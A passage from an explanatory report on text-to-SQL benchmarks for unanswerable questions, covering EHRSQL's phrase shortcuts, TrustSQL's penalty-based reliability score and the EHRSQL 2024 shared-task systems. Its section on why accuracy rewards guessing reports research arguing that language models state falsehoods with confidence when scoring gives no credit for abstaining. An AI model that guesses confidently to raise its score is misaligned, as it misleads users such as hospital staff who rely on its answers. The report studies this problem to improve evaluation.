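They also required precision of at least 99% on the validation set, so at most one returned query in 100 could be wrong. This condition came from EHRSQL's official leaderboard. Among the thresholds that met it, they chose the one with the best recall and F1_exe. On the original test set, the phrase filter raised the beam score's F1_exe from 22.3 to 93.2 and entropy's from 6.5 to 66.0.

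These jumps exaggerate how much the phrases help detect unanswerable questions. Entropy scored 6.5 here and 89.9 in the original paper, with the same kind of model on the same test set. The main difference is the 99% condition. If the model is very confident on a few unanswerable questions, meeting that condition may require a threshold so strict that the system refuses nearly everything. Once the filter catches just those few, the developer can relax the threshold. The filter alone scored only 5.8 under the 99% condition, so many unanswerable questions contain no telltale phrase.

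The percentile threshold is a more useful comparison because it had almost the same recall. Its precision was 88.8%, while the beam score with the filter reached 95.8%, which reduces wrong queries from about 8 to about 3 per 100 questions. The two systems also use different confidence measures, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a list of phrases seems to remove a large part of the errors without any understanding of the question or the database, which makes a high score on EHRSQL hard to interpret.

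### A split that hides the phrases

At the time, the EHRSQL team still kept the test set private. Yang and colleagues therefore made a new validation set and a new test set out of the old validation set:

1. They listed the words that were more than 20 times as common in unanswerable questions as in answerable ones, and the two-word phrases that were more than 16 times as common.
2. They moved the unanswerable questions with these phrases to the new test set, but left five questions per phrase in the new validation set.
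3. They put the other unanswerable questions in the new validation set.
4. They divided the answerable questions at random.

A developer who looks for telltale phrases in the new validation set finds few, while the test set contains many. For comparison, the team also randomly split the old validation set in half. The table shows F1_exe on each test set.

| Method | Original test set | Random split | New split |
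|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 6.5 | 35.2 | 59.5 |
| Entropy and phrase filter | 66.0 | 63.7 | 59.2 |
| Beam score | 22.3 | 44.3 | 60.0 |
| Beam score and phrase filter | 93.2 | 62.9 | 62.1 |

On the new split, the filter adds about two points to the beam score and nothing to the entropy score. On the random split, it adds 19 points to the beam score and 28 to the entropy score, so the smaller number of questions can't explain why the filter helps so little on the new split.

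But the scores with the filter are about the same on both splits. The filter's advantage disappeared mostly because the methods without it improved, and it is not obvious why. Luck may have played a part. On the new validation set, the beam score's precision of 99.4% and recall of 42.4% imply about 161 correct queries and one incorrect query. Another incorrect query above the threshold would have lowered precision below the required 99% and forced a stricter one.

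Other results from the same team are just as erratic. When they varied the cut-offs and the number of questions left behind per phrase, the beam score alone reached 51.5, 16.0 and 6.6 on three further versions of the split. Replacing T5-base with T5-large lowered its result on the main version from 60.0 to 15.0, although a larger model should not be four times worse. Because the results vary this much, a difference of two points is meaningless.

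The new split also leaves the questions unchanged. When the validation set kept nine questions per phrase instead of five, the filter worked again and raised F1_exe from 16.0 to 86.5. Anyone who has read the list of phrases could write the filter by hand, without the validation set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some patterns remain and suggest writing answerable questions that use the same words, which would be a better solution. For example, if the database held the phone numbers of some wards, a system would have to work out which number the user wanted before refusing.

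### Short questions and newer alternatives

The wording of a question is also a clue to whether it can be answered. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, trained a simple classifier on the words of each question, without the schema or any SQL. It reached an AUROC of 0.955, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the probability that the classifier rates a random unanswerable question as more likely to be unanswerable than a random answerable one.

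In their sample of the data, the unanswerable questions came from only about 16 templates. Most of these templates were short topic labels, with a median length of 17 characters, while the answerable templates were full questions. Moving questions between the validation and test sets cannot remove this difference.

The questions are harder for a model that has not trained on them. In the same experiments, GPT-4o, a 2024 model working as an agent that could run several queries before replying, answered a third of the unanswerable questions. A trained detector's score on EHRSQL may therefore mainly reflect how the benchmark's questions were written, while the mistakes of a model given only instructions and the database are better evidence of the questions' real difficulty.

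The EHRSQL team made the test sets public in April 2024 and released a version with corrected queries and more natural questions in March 2026, according to glee4810. Scores on the new version are not strictly comparable with older ones.

*SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025), a benchmark with more varied questions, shares two authors with EHRSQL. It reuses EHRSQL's answerable templates for two of its three hospital databases. GPT-4o drafted most of the unanswerable and ambiguous questions, in six categories, and people then checked the labels and removed near-duplicates. One of the unanswerable questions is "Did patient 10007795 have family visitation during their first ICU stay?" Like the answerable questions, it is a full sentence with a patient number, so a model can't tell from its form that it is unanswerable. One of SCARE's answerable questions begins "Can you tell me the gender of patient",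 and the phrase filter for EHRSQL would refuse it. The drawback of SCARE's approach is that the questions GPT-4o drafted did not come from hospital staff who needed the answers.

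## TrustSQL: penalties for wrong answers

TrustSQL (Lee, Chay et al., 2024) uses a reliability score that subtracts c points for every wrong query. Evaluators choose c to reflect how much harm a wrong answer does, an adjustment that EHRSQL's F1 score doesn't allow. TrustSQL also covers more domains than EHRSQL and groups its unanswerable questions by why they can't be answered.

### Five kinds of unanswerable question

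TrustSQL takes its answerable questions from four existing datasets: ATIS (airline flights), Advising (university courses), EHRSQL and Spider. It excludes BIRD because that dataset's questions depend on background knowledge supplied with them. TrustSQL also repairs many questions in ATIS and Advising, including some whose gold queries returned nothing.

TrustSQL then adds to each of its four test sets as many unanswerable questions as answerable ones, 2,470 in total. GPT-4 helped write some of them, and the team reviewed its output by hand. The training and validation sets contain no unanswerable questions, so developers have to find examples elsewhere or do without.

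The questions fall into five kinds of roughly equal size. The patient examples below are invented and refer to the small hospital table from earlier.

| Kind | Why no query answers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar column | It needs an invented column whose name resembles a real one | The "attendance capacity" of a show, where the table has attendance |
| Related column | It needs an invented column that would fit the table's subject | The date a patient went home |
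| Unrelated column | It needs an invented column that has little to do with the table | A patient's favourite film |
| Beyond SQL | It needs more than a database query | Which features influence attendance the most |
| Outside knowledge | It needs facts that no such database would hold | How diversity benefits an orchestra |

The question about attendance capacity is the one where the system averaged the attendance column and returned 1326.4.

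Because the team invented columns instead of deleting existing ones, the schema has no gaps for a model to detect. But the wording of a question can still reveal that a column is missing, and a person has to check that the existing columns don't hold the answer in another form.

### Which kinds are hardest to catch

Lee and colleagues tested two filters that read the question and the schema before a model writes any SQL. One was SQLCoder-7B-2, an open model for writing SQL, which they fine-tuned on TriageSQL, and the other was GPT-4o with examples in its prompt. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions each filter caught, from its worst dataset to its best.

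| Kind | Filter trained on TriageSQL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Similar column | 38.0–61.3% | 78.4–96.1% |
| Related column | 62.6–96.0% | 72.5–99.0% |
| Unrelated column | 84.5–98.4% | 98.0–100% |
| Beyond SQL | 26.0–71.7% | 91.0–99.1% |
| Outside knowledge | 96.1–99.0% | 99.2–100% |

Both filters caught nearly all the questions that need outside knowledge. They did worse on questions about invented columns when the column was similar to a real one, which fits the earlier suspicion that such questions are hard.

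On Spider, the filter trained on TriageSQL caught only 26% of questions beyond SQL, although this had been RoBERTa's best class on TriageSQL itself. TriageSQL's examples of this class are mostly statements, while TrustSQL's are real questions.

The same filter also rejected 45% of the answerable questions on ATIS, 63% on Advising and 50% on EHRSQL, but only 5% on Spider. TriageSQL takes some of its answerable questions from Spider, so the filter was probably rejecting questions that looked unfamiliar. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern and wrongly refused about 3 to 4% of answerable questions on the first three datasets and 27% on Spider. Its prompt included 16 answerable questions about the same database for the first three datasets, but the examples for Spider came from other databases.

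### How the reliability score works

The reliability score, RS(c), is the average number of points per question, which this section multiplies by 100. Each question has one of five possible outcomes. The last column applies them to the system from the EHRSQL example, which was tested on 100 questions, 67 of them answerable.

| Outcome | Points | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right query | 1 | 60 |
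| False refusal | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong query for an answerable question | −c | 3 |
| Any query for an unanswerable question | −c | 7 |
| Abstention on an unanswerable question | 1 | 26 |

With no penalty, the system earns 60 points for correct queries and 26 for correct abstentions, so RS(0) is 86. With c = 10, its ten wrong queries subtract 100 points, so RS(10) is −14. A system that abstains on everything earns 33 whatever the penalty, because 33 of the questions are unanswerable.

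Lee and colleagues report results for three penalties:

- **c = 0** ignores the harm of wrong answers. If every question is answerable, RS(0) is the same as execution accuracy.
- **c = 10** makes one wrong query cancel ten right responses.
- **c = N**, where N is the number of test questions, makes a single wrong query push the total below zero even if everything else is right.

The general formula is simple. Let W be the share of all questions that get a wrong query, including any query for an unanswerable question. Each of these earns 0 when there is no penalty and −c otherwise, while every other outcome earns the same for any c. Therefore

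RS(c) = RS(0) − c × W.

If RS(0) and W are in points out of 100, the example gives 86 − 10c. Liu and colleagues call W "risk".

Given RS(0) and W, readers can calculate the score for any penalty c and find the penalty at which the system does no better than abstaining on every question. In the example, 86 − 10c equals 33 when c is 5.3. By this measure, a hospital that thinks a wrong answer does six times as much harm as a right one does good should not use the system.

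The score also corrects F1's ranking of the two systems in the EHRSQL example. The cautious system returned 55 right queries and 4 wrong ones, and the bold system returned 62 and 12. The example doesn't give the number of wrong queries that were for unanswerable questions, so we can only bound RS(10), which is at least 44 for the cautious system and at most −32 for the bold one.

The idea comes from research on questions about images. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) gave credit for an answer that was at least partly right, subtracted c points for one that was entirely wrong, and gave 0 for abstaining, with c set to 1, 10 or 100. Its best models had an accuracy above 70%. But when they used their own probabilities to decide when to abstain, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions if at most 1% of their answers could be wrong.

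TrustSQL adds the point for abstaining on an unanswerable question. Differences between systems stay the same if we subtract the score for abstaining on every question from each system's score. Abstaining then always earns 0, as in Whitehead and colleagues' version, and a query for an unanswerable question loses c + 1 points instead of c. The extra point matters a lot when c is 0 and very little when c is 10.

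### When answering pays

The penalty also determines how sure a system should be before it returns a query. Let p be the probability that its query is right and u the probability that the question is unanswerable. If the system answers, it earns 1 with probability p and loses c otherwise, so its expected score is

p − c(1 − p).

If it abstains, it earns 1 when the question is unanswerable and 0 when it isn't, so its expected score is u. Answering is better when p − c(1 − p) > u, which simplifies to

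p > (c + u) / (1 + c).

With c = 10 and u = 0.05, the threshold for answering is 10.05/11, or about 0.914, so the system should abstain even when its query is 90% likely to be right.

There is a second condition. A query can only be right if the question is answerable, so p can't be higher than 1 − u. Putting p = 1 − u into the inequality shows that answering can pay only if

u < 1 / (c + 2).

For c = 10, the limit is 1/12, or about 8.3%. Suppose the ward manager asks how many patients went home in May, and the system estimates a 10% chance that the database has no record of this. It should abstain, even if its query would certainly be right in the other 90% of cases.

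| Penalty c | Bar for p if u = 0 | Bar for p if u = 5% | Answering never pays if u is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.914 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.990 | Never pays | 1.0% |

Song and colleagues use the same rule to decide when a text-to-SQL agent should withhold its answer. They trace it to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should abstain. In practice, they leave u out of the threshold and use c/(1 + c), because a separate filter has already removed most unanswerable questions. Using the exact threshold changed none of their scores by more than one point out of 100.

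The rule works only if p is well calibrated, meaning that answers with an estimate of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Song and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate whether GPT-4o-mini's answers were right. Before they corrected its estimates, it gave 44% of the answers a probability of at least 0.9, but only 71% of those were right. With c = 10, returning those answers would lose about 2.2 points per answer on average, even though their estimates are all close to or above the bar.

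### Why accuracy rewards guessing

When c and u are both 0, the bar is 0 and the system should answer every question, however unlikely it is to be right. Spider and BIRD score answers this way, and so do most tests of language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. They prove that abstaining is never the best response on such a test, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining.

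Accuracy treats a wrong answer the same as an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and almost never abstained. The second answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The first is slightly more accurate, but if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the second scores −4.

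Developers tune their models to do well on the main benchmarks, so Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra tests with penalties will change much. They want to change how the main benchmarks are scored instead. TrustSQL is a separate benchmark, so by this argument developers may still care more about a high rank on Spider or BIRD than about a good reliability score.

They also want the instructions for every question to state how confident the model must be to answer. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A requirement of 90% gives a penalty of 9, which is the same as the rule above with u = 0. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust how cautious it is. If the penalty is secret, no model can be the best at every setting unless it is always right, because heavier penalties favor more cautious models.

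The proof shows what a model should do to maximize its score, but it is harder to say how much of models' guessing this explains, because a model may also guess for other reasons. For instance, a text-to-SQL model trained only on answerable questions has never seen an example of abstaining.

### What the 2024 systems scored

Lee and colleagues tested 14 combinations of text-to-SQL models and abstention methods. Half used open models, with T5-3B trained on each dataset to write the queries. The other half used GPT-3.5 instead, because GPT-4 was too expensive, and some of these added GPT-4o to check the question, the query or both. All these models are now very old, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

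The team published how many right and wrong queries each system returned, which is enough to work out every score. Each cell in this table gives RS(0) and then RS(10):

| System | ATIS | Advising | EHRSQL | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o checks the question, GPT-3.5 answers | 88.9 / −2.5 | 88.7 / −3.2 | 85.3 / −48.0 | 67.1 / −126.5 |
| The same, and GPT-4o also checks the query | 54.5 / 51.4 | 58.9 / 45.8 | 57.4 / 46.7 | 67.6 / −41.5 |
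| GPT-3.5 answers only if five attempts agree | 66.2 / 41.0 | 67.4 / 40.2 | 73.4 / 45.0 | 50.7 / 29.8 |
| T5 with an entropy threshold | 63.8 / 6.0 | 74.6 / 28.6 | 85.3 / 36.1 | 58.3 / −71.7 |
| T5 with a distance threshold | 67.5 / −9.1 | 57.1 / −315.3 | 67.6 / 14.1 | 50.1 / 50.1 |
| Abstain on everything | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

With no penalty, checking only the question was the best approach. It led on ATIS and Advising, and on EHRSQL it tied with T5, whether T5 used a threshold on entropy or on the probability of the query's tokens. On Spider, the highest score was 75.0, for a version in which GPT-3.5 used DIN-SQL, a more elaborate prompt built around Spider.

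With c = 10, the systems that led on the first three datasets checked both the question and the query. The identity explains the change. On ATIS, adding the second check cut the number of wrong queries from 87 to 3, which raises the score by about 88 points at c = 10. It also cut the number of correct queries from 376 to 43, which lowers the score by about 35 points at any penalty.

With c = 10, only two of the 56 results (14 systems on four datasets) were above 50, the score for abstaining on every question. Both came from systems that answered very few questions. The one on ATIS scored 51.4 by answering 46 of the 476 answerable questions, 43 of them correctly. The one on Spider scored 50.1 by answering one question out of 1,054 correctly and abstaining on the rest. It was also the only one of the 56 to have a positive score with c = N.

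That system was T5 with a distance threshold, which abstains when the model's internal representation of a question is too far from those of the training questions. Spider's test databases don't appear in its training set, which may be why almost every question fell beyond the threshold. The same method did very badly on Advising, where it returned queries for 269 of the 533 unanswerable questions.

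Many of the wrong queries were for questions that needed a query structure missing from the training data. Without abstaining, T5 correctly answered 73% of medium-difficulty ATIS questions when the structure was in its training data and 22% when it was not. GPT-3.5's accuracy also fell, from 93% to 47.5%. Its prompt contained examples from the same database, and these were less helpful when the structure was new. A system that is wrong half the time can't score well under a heavy penalty if it can't identify which of its answers are wrong.

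The results with c = 10 probably understate how well the T5 systems could have done. TrustSQL sorted validation queries from most to least confident, counted 1 for each right query and −1 for each wrong one, and set the threshold where the running total was highest. At that point, the next query is about as likely to be wrong as right, so the threshold suits a penalty of about 1. A penalty of 10 calls for queries that are at least 91% likely to be right. The published prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o didn't mention a penalty either. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, the systems were tested without being given the marking scheme.

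Song and colleagues did adjust the confidence threshold to the penalty, in experiments on EHRSQL's questions in 2026. Only 3% of the questions in their own sample were unanswerable, so a system that always abstained would score 3. Their GPT-4o agent scored 8 with c = 1, −108 with c = 4 and −302 with c = 9. When a trained classifier withheld the agent's less reliable answers, the scores became 24, 2 and 3. With c = 1, the classifier made the system clearly more useful than one that always abstained. The system answered 55% of the questions instead of 84%, and 69% of its answers were right instead of 54%. With the heavier penalties, the classifier withheld almost every answer, because it rated only three as more than 90% likely to be right.

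This supports the idea that tuning matters, but also shows its limits. A good threshold can prevent a score of −302, but a model can score higher than it would by always abstaining only if it has enough answers that are very likely to be right. A stronger model than GPT-4o could have many more such answers.

### When a positive score is still too low

When half the questions are unanswerable, a system that never answers scores 50. The first version of the TrustSQL paper is therefore too generous in treating a positive score as a sign that a system does more good than harm. On EHRSQL with c = 10, T5 with an entropy threshold scored 36.1, about 14 points lower than a system that never answers.

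In the same version of the paper, Lee and colleagues list the score for abstaining on every question beside the other results, and note that no system beat it under the heavier penalties. They take this as evidence that the benchmark is hard. It also means that zero is the wrong threshold for judging whether a system is useful. Subtracting the score for abstaining on every question, as Whitehead and colleagues' scoring does in effect, would make zero the right threshold.

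The penalty c = N has a different problem, which is that its scores are not comparable between datasets of different sizes. Each wrong query takes 100 points off the final score, regardless of how many questions the test has. The ATIS system with 3 wrong queries among 952 questions therefore gets 54.5 − 300, or about −245. If the test had twice as many questions and the system made mistakes at the same rate, it would make 6 and get about −545.

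Lee and colleagues use this setting for places such as hospitals, where they think any wrong answer could cause serious harm. A pass mark of no mistakes is easy to explain, but a test of this size can't show that a system is safe enough for such a penalty. With c = 952, a query has to be about 99.9% likely to be right before answering scores better than abstaining on average. Even a system that answered 952 questions without a mistake could have a true error rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A fixed penalty of 100 or 1,000, reported with the uncertainty in the result, would be easier to interpret.

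A single value of c also penalizes all mistakes equally, so a wrong count of last month's visitors gets the same penalty as a wrong drug dose. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own proposal, saying that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm but would differ for each problem, application and group of users.

### The share of unanswerable questions

Half of TrustSQL's test questions are unanswerable because the team chose that share, and it can decide which system wins. For the first version of the paper, they scored each system on three mixes of questions, with 0%, 20% and 50% unanswerable. These are two of the results on EHRSQL's questions with no penalty:

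| Share unanswerable | T5 with a distance threshold | GPT-3.5 answers only if five attempts agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| 20% | 70.2 | 61.0 |
| 50% | 54.2 | 74.3 |

T5 is far ahead when every question is answerable, but the two systems would tie if about 29% of questions were unanswerable, and T5 is far behind when half are. A developer who looks only at the last row could choose the wrong system for a hospital where staff rarely ask for missing data.

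Publishing several mixes is a reasonable answer to this objection, and a reader can fill in the rest. If A is a system's average score on the answerable questions, B its average on the unanswerable ones and s the share of unanswerable questions, its overall score is

(1 − s)A + sB.

Song and colleagues made this kind of adjustment to their own results. With c = 1, their system scored 21 points higher than one that always abstains when 3% of the questions were unanswerable. Its lead would fall to 16 points at 20% and 12 points at 33%, because a system that always abstains scores higher as the share of unanswerable questions rises. The adjustment assumes that the extra unanswerable questions are like those already in the test, which is doubtful for EHRSQL, where such questions come from a few templates.

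### When the gold query is wrong

A heavy penalty also magnifies the effect of errors in the benchmark. Suppose that 2% of a test's questions have a wrong gold query, and a system answers every question correctly. Under execution accuracy, it would lose 2 percentage points. With c = 10, it would lose 22, because on each of those questions it would miss the 1 point it should have earned and lose another 10 as a penalty. With c = N, a single wrong gold query would give it a negative score. Even 2% is optimistic, given how many errors Jin, Zhu and colleagues found in BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow.

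The score also depends on the rule for comparing results. EHRSQL's official rule requires an exact match, which can reject an answer for its format, such as 90 where the gold query returns 90.0. Song and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini judge whether two results meant the same thing. With c = 4, GPT-4o-mini accepted 79% of the answers that GPT-4o's classifier let through, while 66% matched exactly. For the same answers, the system scored 1 point below a system that abstains on every question when GPT-4o-mini judged the results, and 11 points below it under the exact rule.

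Neither rule is clearly right. When two people checked a sample of the answers that failed the exact match, the judge agreed with them only 74% of the time, with mistakes in both directions. Under a penalty of 4 or more, a difference of a few points between two systems may therefore come from how the answers were marked.

These problems are easier to see if a benchmark publishes the counts behind the score. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) cites TrustSQL's penalties but reports right answers, refusals and wrong answers separately. If a benchmark also separates the counts for answerable and unanswerable questions, readers can calculate the score for whatever penalty and share of unanswerable questions they choose.

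## The EHRSQL 2024 competition: eight systems under one penalty

EHRSQL 2024 was a competition to build a text-to-SQL system that rarely gives hospital staff a wrong answer. Eight teams finished it, and the organizers ranked them by RS(10), the reliability score with a ten-point penalty for each wrong query. The teams knew the penalty in advance and could tune their systems for it. Seven of the eight scored higher than a system that abstains on every question. In TrustSQL, only two of the 56 results beat that baseline at the same penalty.

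### The task

The questions are based on EHRSQL's poll of hospital staff in Korea. The database is the demo version of MIMIC-IV, which holds the records of 100 American patients in 17 tables. According to *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*, the organizers added harder unanswerable questions, similar to TrustSQL's, and left some query structures out of the training data.

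| | Questions | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,124 | 450 (9%) |
| Validation | 1,163 | 232 (20%) |
| Test | 1,167 | 233 (20%) |

Teams received gold queries for the training set only. For the other two sets, they uploaded their queries to a website that returned the scores.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *KU-DMIS at EHRSQL 2024*, sorted all 450 unanswerable training questions by hand. They found that 83 need outside knowledge and 115 ask for data that the database lacks. The other 252, such as "Do you know what type of blood patient 1903 has?", contain a patient number of the wrong length. Patient numbers in MIMIC-IV have eight digits, so a model could learn to refuse these questions by counting digits. Yang and colleagues found a similar shortcut in EHRSQL's wording.

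### Counting the mistakes

The leaderboard gives only scores, but readers can work out the counts behind them. Each wrong query puts RS(N) another 100 points below RS(0). The winning team had an RS(0) of 88.17 and an RS(N) of −711.83, a difference of 800 points, so it returned 8 wrong queries. Its RS(0) means that 88.17% of its 1,167 responses, or 1,029, were right. The 130 responses that were neither right nor wrong queries must be false refusals. The last three columns of the table give the counts calculated this way for every team.

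| Team | RS(0) | RS(10) | RS(N) | Right responses | Wrong queries | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.17 | 81.32 | −711.83 | 1,029 | 8 | 130 |
| PromptMind | 82.60 | 74.89 | −817.40 | 964 | 9 | 194 |
| ProbGate | 81.92 | 74.21 | −818.08 | 956 | 9 | 202 |
| KU-DMIS | 72.07 | 59.21 | −1,427.93 | 841 | 15 | 311 |
| AIRI (listed as oleg1996) | 68.89 | 44.04 | −2,831.11 | 804 | 29 | 334 |
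| LTRC-IIITH | 66.84 | 43.70 | −2,633.16 | 780 | 27 | 360 |
| Saama Technologies | 53.21 | 36.08 | −1,946.79 | 621 | 20 | 526 |
| Project PRIMUS (listed as TEAM_optimist) | 14.14 | −713.37 | −84,885.86 | 165 | 849 | 153 |
| Abstain on everything | 19.97 | 19.97 | 19.97 | 233 | 0 | 934 |

The top three teams made almost the same number of mistakes. The winner came first because it refused fewer answerable questions, though it still refused about one in seven. The difference between 8 and 9 wrong queries is within chance variation, since a system that averages 8 mistakes on tests of this size could easily make anywhere from 3 to 14 on a single test.

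Below fourth place, the order depends on the penalty. AIRI, LTRC-IIITH and Saama finished in that order under RS(10), but RS(N) reverses it because Saama made the fewest mistakes of the three. LTRC-IIITH overtakes AIRI once the penalty exceeds 12. Saama passes AIRI at about 20 and LTRC-IIITH at about 23, but these last two changes matter little because at a penalty of about 20 all three do no better than abstaining on every question. The winner stays ahead of that baseline up to a penalty of about 99.

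Even with no penalty, Project PRIMUS would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, because it gave only 165 correct responses and 233 questions were unanswerable.

### The winner: training on guessed labels

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *LG AI Research & KAIST at EHRSQL 2024*, worried that 450 unanswerable questions were too few to learn from, and that the training questions differed a lot from those in the test. Their answer was self-training, which means training a model on its own output:

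1. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the whole training set. The prompt contained the schema and told the model to write "null" if no query could answer the question.
2. They ran this model on the validation and test questions and collected those for which it wrote "null".
3. They added these questions to the training data, labeled as unanswerable, and fine-tuned again.
4. The final model wrote its queries, and the system abstained when the highest token entropy in a query was above a threshold, as EHRSQL's baseline does.
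5. The system ran the remaining queries and abstained if a query caused an error or returned nothing.

The labels in step 3 are guesses. They give the model examples of the unanswerable questions it will face in the test, but any wrong label trains it to refuse a question that has an answer.

Jo and colleagues published tests of different models, prompts and filters, but no comparison with and without the second round of training. It is therefore unclear how much self-training contributed to the win. Their results for the two filters on the validation set imply these counts:

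| Filters | Right responses | Wrong queries | RS(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 940 | 175 | −69.94 |
| Running each query | 1,093 | 10 | 85.38 |
| Running each query, then entropy | 1,051 | 2 | 88.65 |

Most of the improvement came from running the queries, which removed 165 wrong queries and added 153 right responses. Replacing a query with an abstention is right only if the question is unanswerable, so at least 153 of the removed queries were for unanswerable questions. The unusual patient numbers probably explain many of these, because a query about a patient who doesn't exist returns nothing.

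The entropy filter removed 8 more wrong queries, along with 42 right responses. That is worthwhile at a penalty of 10, but at a penalty of 5 it lowered the score from 89.68 to 89.51.

When Jo and colleagues removed the information about unanswerable questions from the prompt, the number of wrong queries rose from 2 to 14, while the number of right responses barely changed.

### PromptMind: three models must agree

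The runner-up, described by Gundabathula and Kolar (2024) in *PromptMind Team at EHRSQL-2024*, used GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Each model received the schema, sample column values and the training questions most similar to the new one, with their gold queries. The system ran all three queries and returned an answer only if the results matched. This design relied on the idea that a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, so two models that make independent mistakes will rarely arrive at the same wrong result.

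To find similar questions, the team combined a general measure of similarity in meaning with one trained on medical papers, because the general measure had trouble with clinical terms. Even without fine-tuning, examples chosen by the general measure alone raised GPT-3.5's RS(10) from −440 to 8.

The scores for each combination of models imply these counts on the test set:

| Models that must agree | Right responses | Wrong queries | RS(10) |
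|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 1,033 | 56 | 40.53 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 alone | 1,028 | 76 | 22.96 |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 1,038 | 82 | 18.68 |
| GPT-4 and Opus | 987 | 22 | 65.72 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 990 | 15 | 71.97 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Opus | 993 | 14 | 73.09 |
| All three | 964 | 9 | 74.89 |

The models' mistakes were far from independent. GPT-4 and Opus agreed on 22 wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 4 questions, and they would not always have returned the same wrong result. Pairs that included the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 shared fewer mistakes, even though GPT-3.5 is a weaker model than GPT-4. Gundabathula and Kolar conclude that fine-tuning made it behave differently from the other models, and so made it a better check on them.

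Adding the third model to the best pair removed 5 wrong queries but also lost 29 right responses. It therefore raises the score only when the penalty is above about 6, and it requires running another model on every question. Some of the nine remaining errors may be due to incorrect gold queries, which is a possibility when three models return the same "wrong" result.

### ProbGate: ranking queries by their doubtful tokens

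The third team took the opposite approach to the winner and removed every unanswerable question from the training data. Kim, Han and Kim (2024), in *ProbGate at EHRSQL 2024*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 4,674 answerable questions, so it learned only to write queries. A separate step, ProbGate, then decided which queries to withhold:

1. It takes the log probability of each token in the query. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a log probability of −0.01, and one with a probability of 0.6 has −0.51.
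2. It ignores SQL keywords such as SELECT and WHERE, because a model is more likely to make up a column or a value than a keyword.
3. It averages the ten lowest log probabilities that remain.
4. It ranks all the test questions by this average and abstains on the 425 with the lowest values.
5. It runs the other queries and abstains if one causes an error.

A single uncertain token counts for less here than in EHRSQL's baseline. Suppose a model asked about discharges gives the column admitted_on a probability of 0.6 and every other token 0.99. The average of the ten lowest log-probabilities is then −0.06, compared with −0.01 for a query with no uncertain token. The baseline's highest-entropy rule would score the query only on that column name.

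Without any filter, the fine-tuned model answered all 1,167 questions and got 309 wrong, including all 233 unanswerable ones. When ProbGate withheld the 450 lowest-ranked queries, wrong answers fell to 15, and the check for errors reduced them to 9. Withholding 425 queries instead of 450 then added 25 correct responses and no mistakes.

On the validation set, the team compared ProbGate with classifiers trained to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The system returned 11 wrong queries with ProbGate, 70 with a GPT-3.5 classifier and 82 with a T5 classifier. Kim, Han and Kim attribute the classifiers' worse results to differences between the training and validation questions. The classifiers also did worse because they can't catch a wrong query for an answerable question, whereas a low log probability can indicate either an unanswerable question or a wrong query.

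### KU-DMIS: rewriting the question and voting

Kim, Kim and colleagues' results show how much harder the test was than the training data. Their fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had an RS(10) of 91 on training questions held back for checking, 51 on the validation set and 14 on the test set. They saw that the test questions strayed from the templates behind the training data, and built a system that brings them closer:

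1. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the question in the style of similar training questions and templates.
2. The fine-tuned model writes a draft query, which shows which tables it considers relevant.
3. The same model writes the query again, this time with descriptions of every column in those tables.
4. The system runs the query, corrects wrong table and column names where it can, and abstains if there is still an error.
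5. GPT-4 Turbo checks whether the query fits the question, and the system takes a majority vote over several queries.

Rewriting the questions was the most successful change to the single model. It raised the number of right responses from 911 to 940 and cut wrong queries from 75 to 47. The second draft also reduced wrong queries, to 58, with almost no loss of right responses. The full system with voting cut wrong queries to 15, but its right responses dropped to 841.

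PromptMind removed 47 wrong queries and lost 69 right responses when it went from GPT-4 alone to an agreement rule across three models. KU-DMIS removed fewer wrong queries, going from 47 to 15, and lost more right responses, 99. The two systems differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Gundabathula and Kolar's view that asking the same model repeatedly often reproduces the same mistake.

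Rewriting a question to look like a familiar one is also risky. If a system rewrote "How many patients went home in May?" as a question about admissions, it would turn an unanswerable question into an answerable one, and the result could pass every later check.

### Chains of separate checks

Other teams divided the work among separate components. AIRI used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to screen the questions. A fine-tuned T5-3B model generated the queries, and a verifier checked the SQL.

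In *LTRC-IIITH at EHRSQL 2024*, Thomas, Mishra and colleagues (2024) built a similar chain from SQLCoder-7B-2. They fine-tuned one copy to detect unanswerable questions and another to write SQL. They trained the first on the 450 unanswerable questions in the training data and an equal number of answerable ones. The system then ran each query to catch errors and checked the model's confidence.
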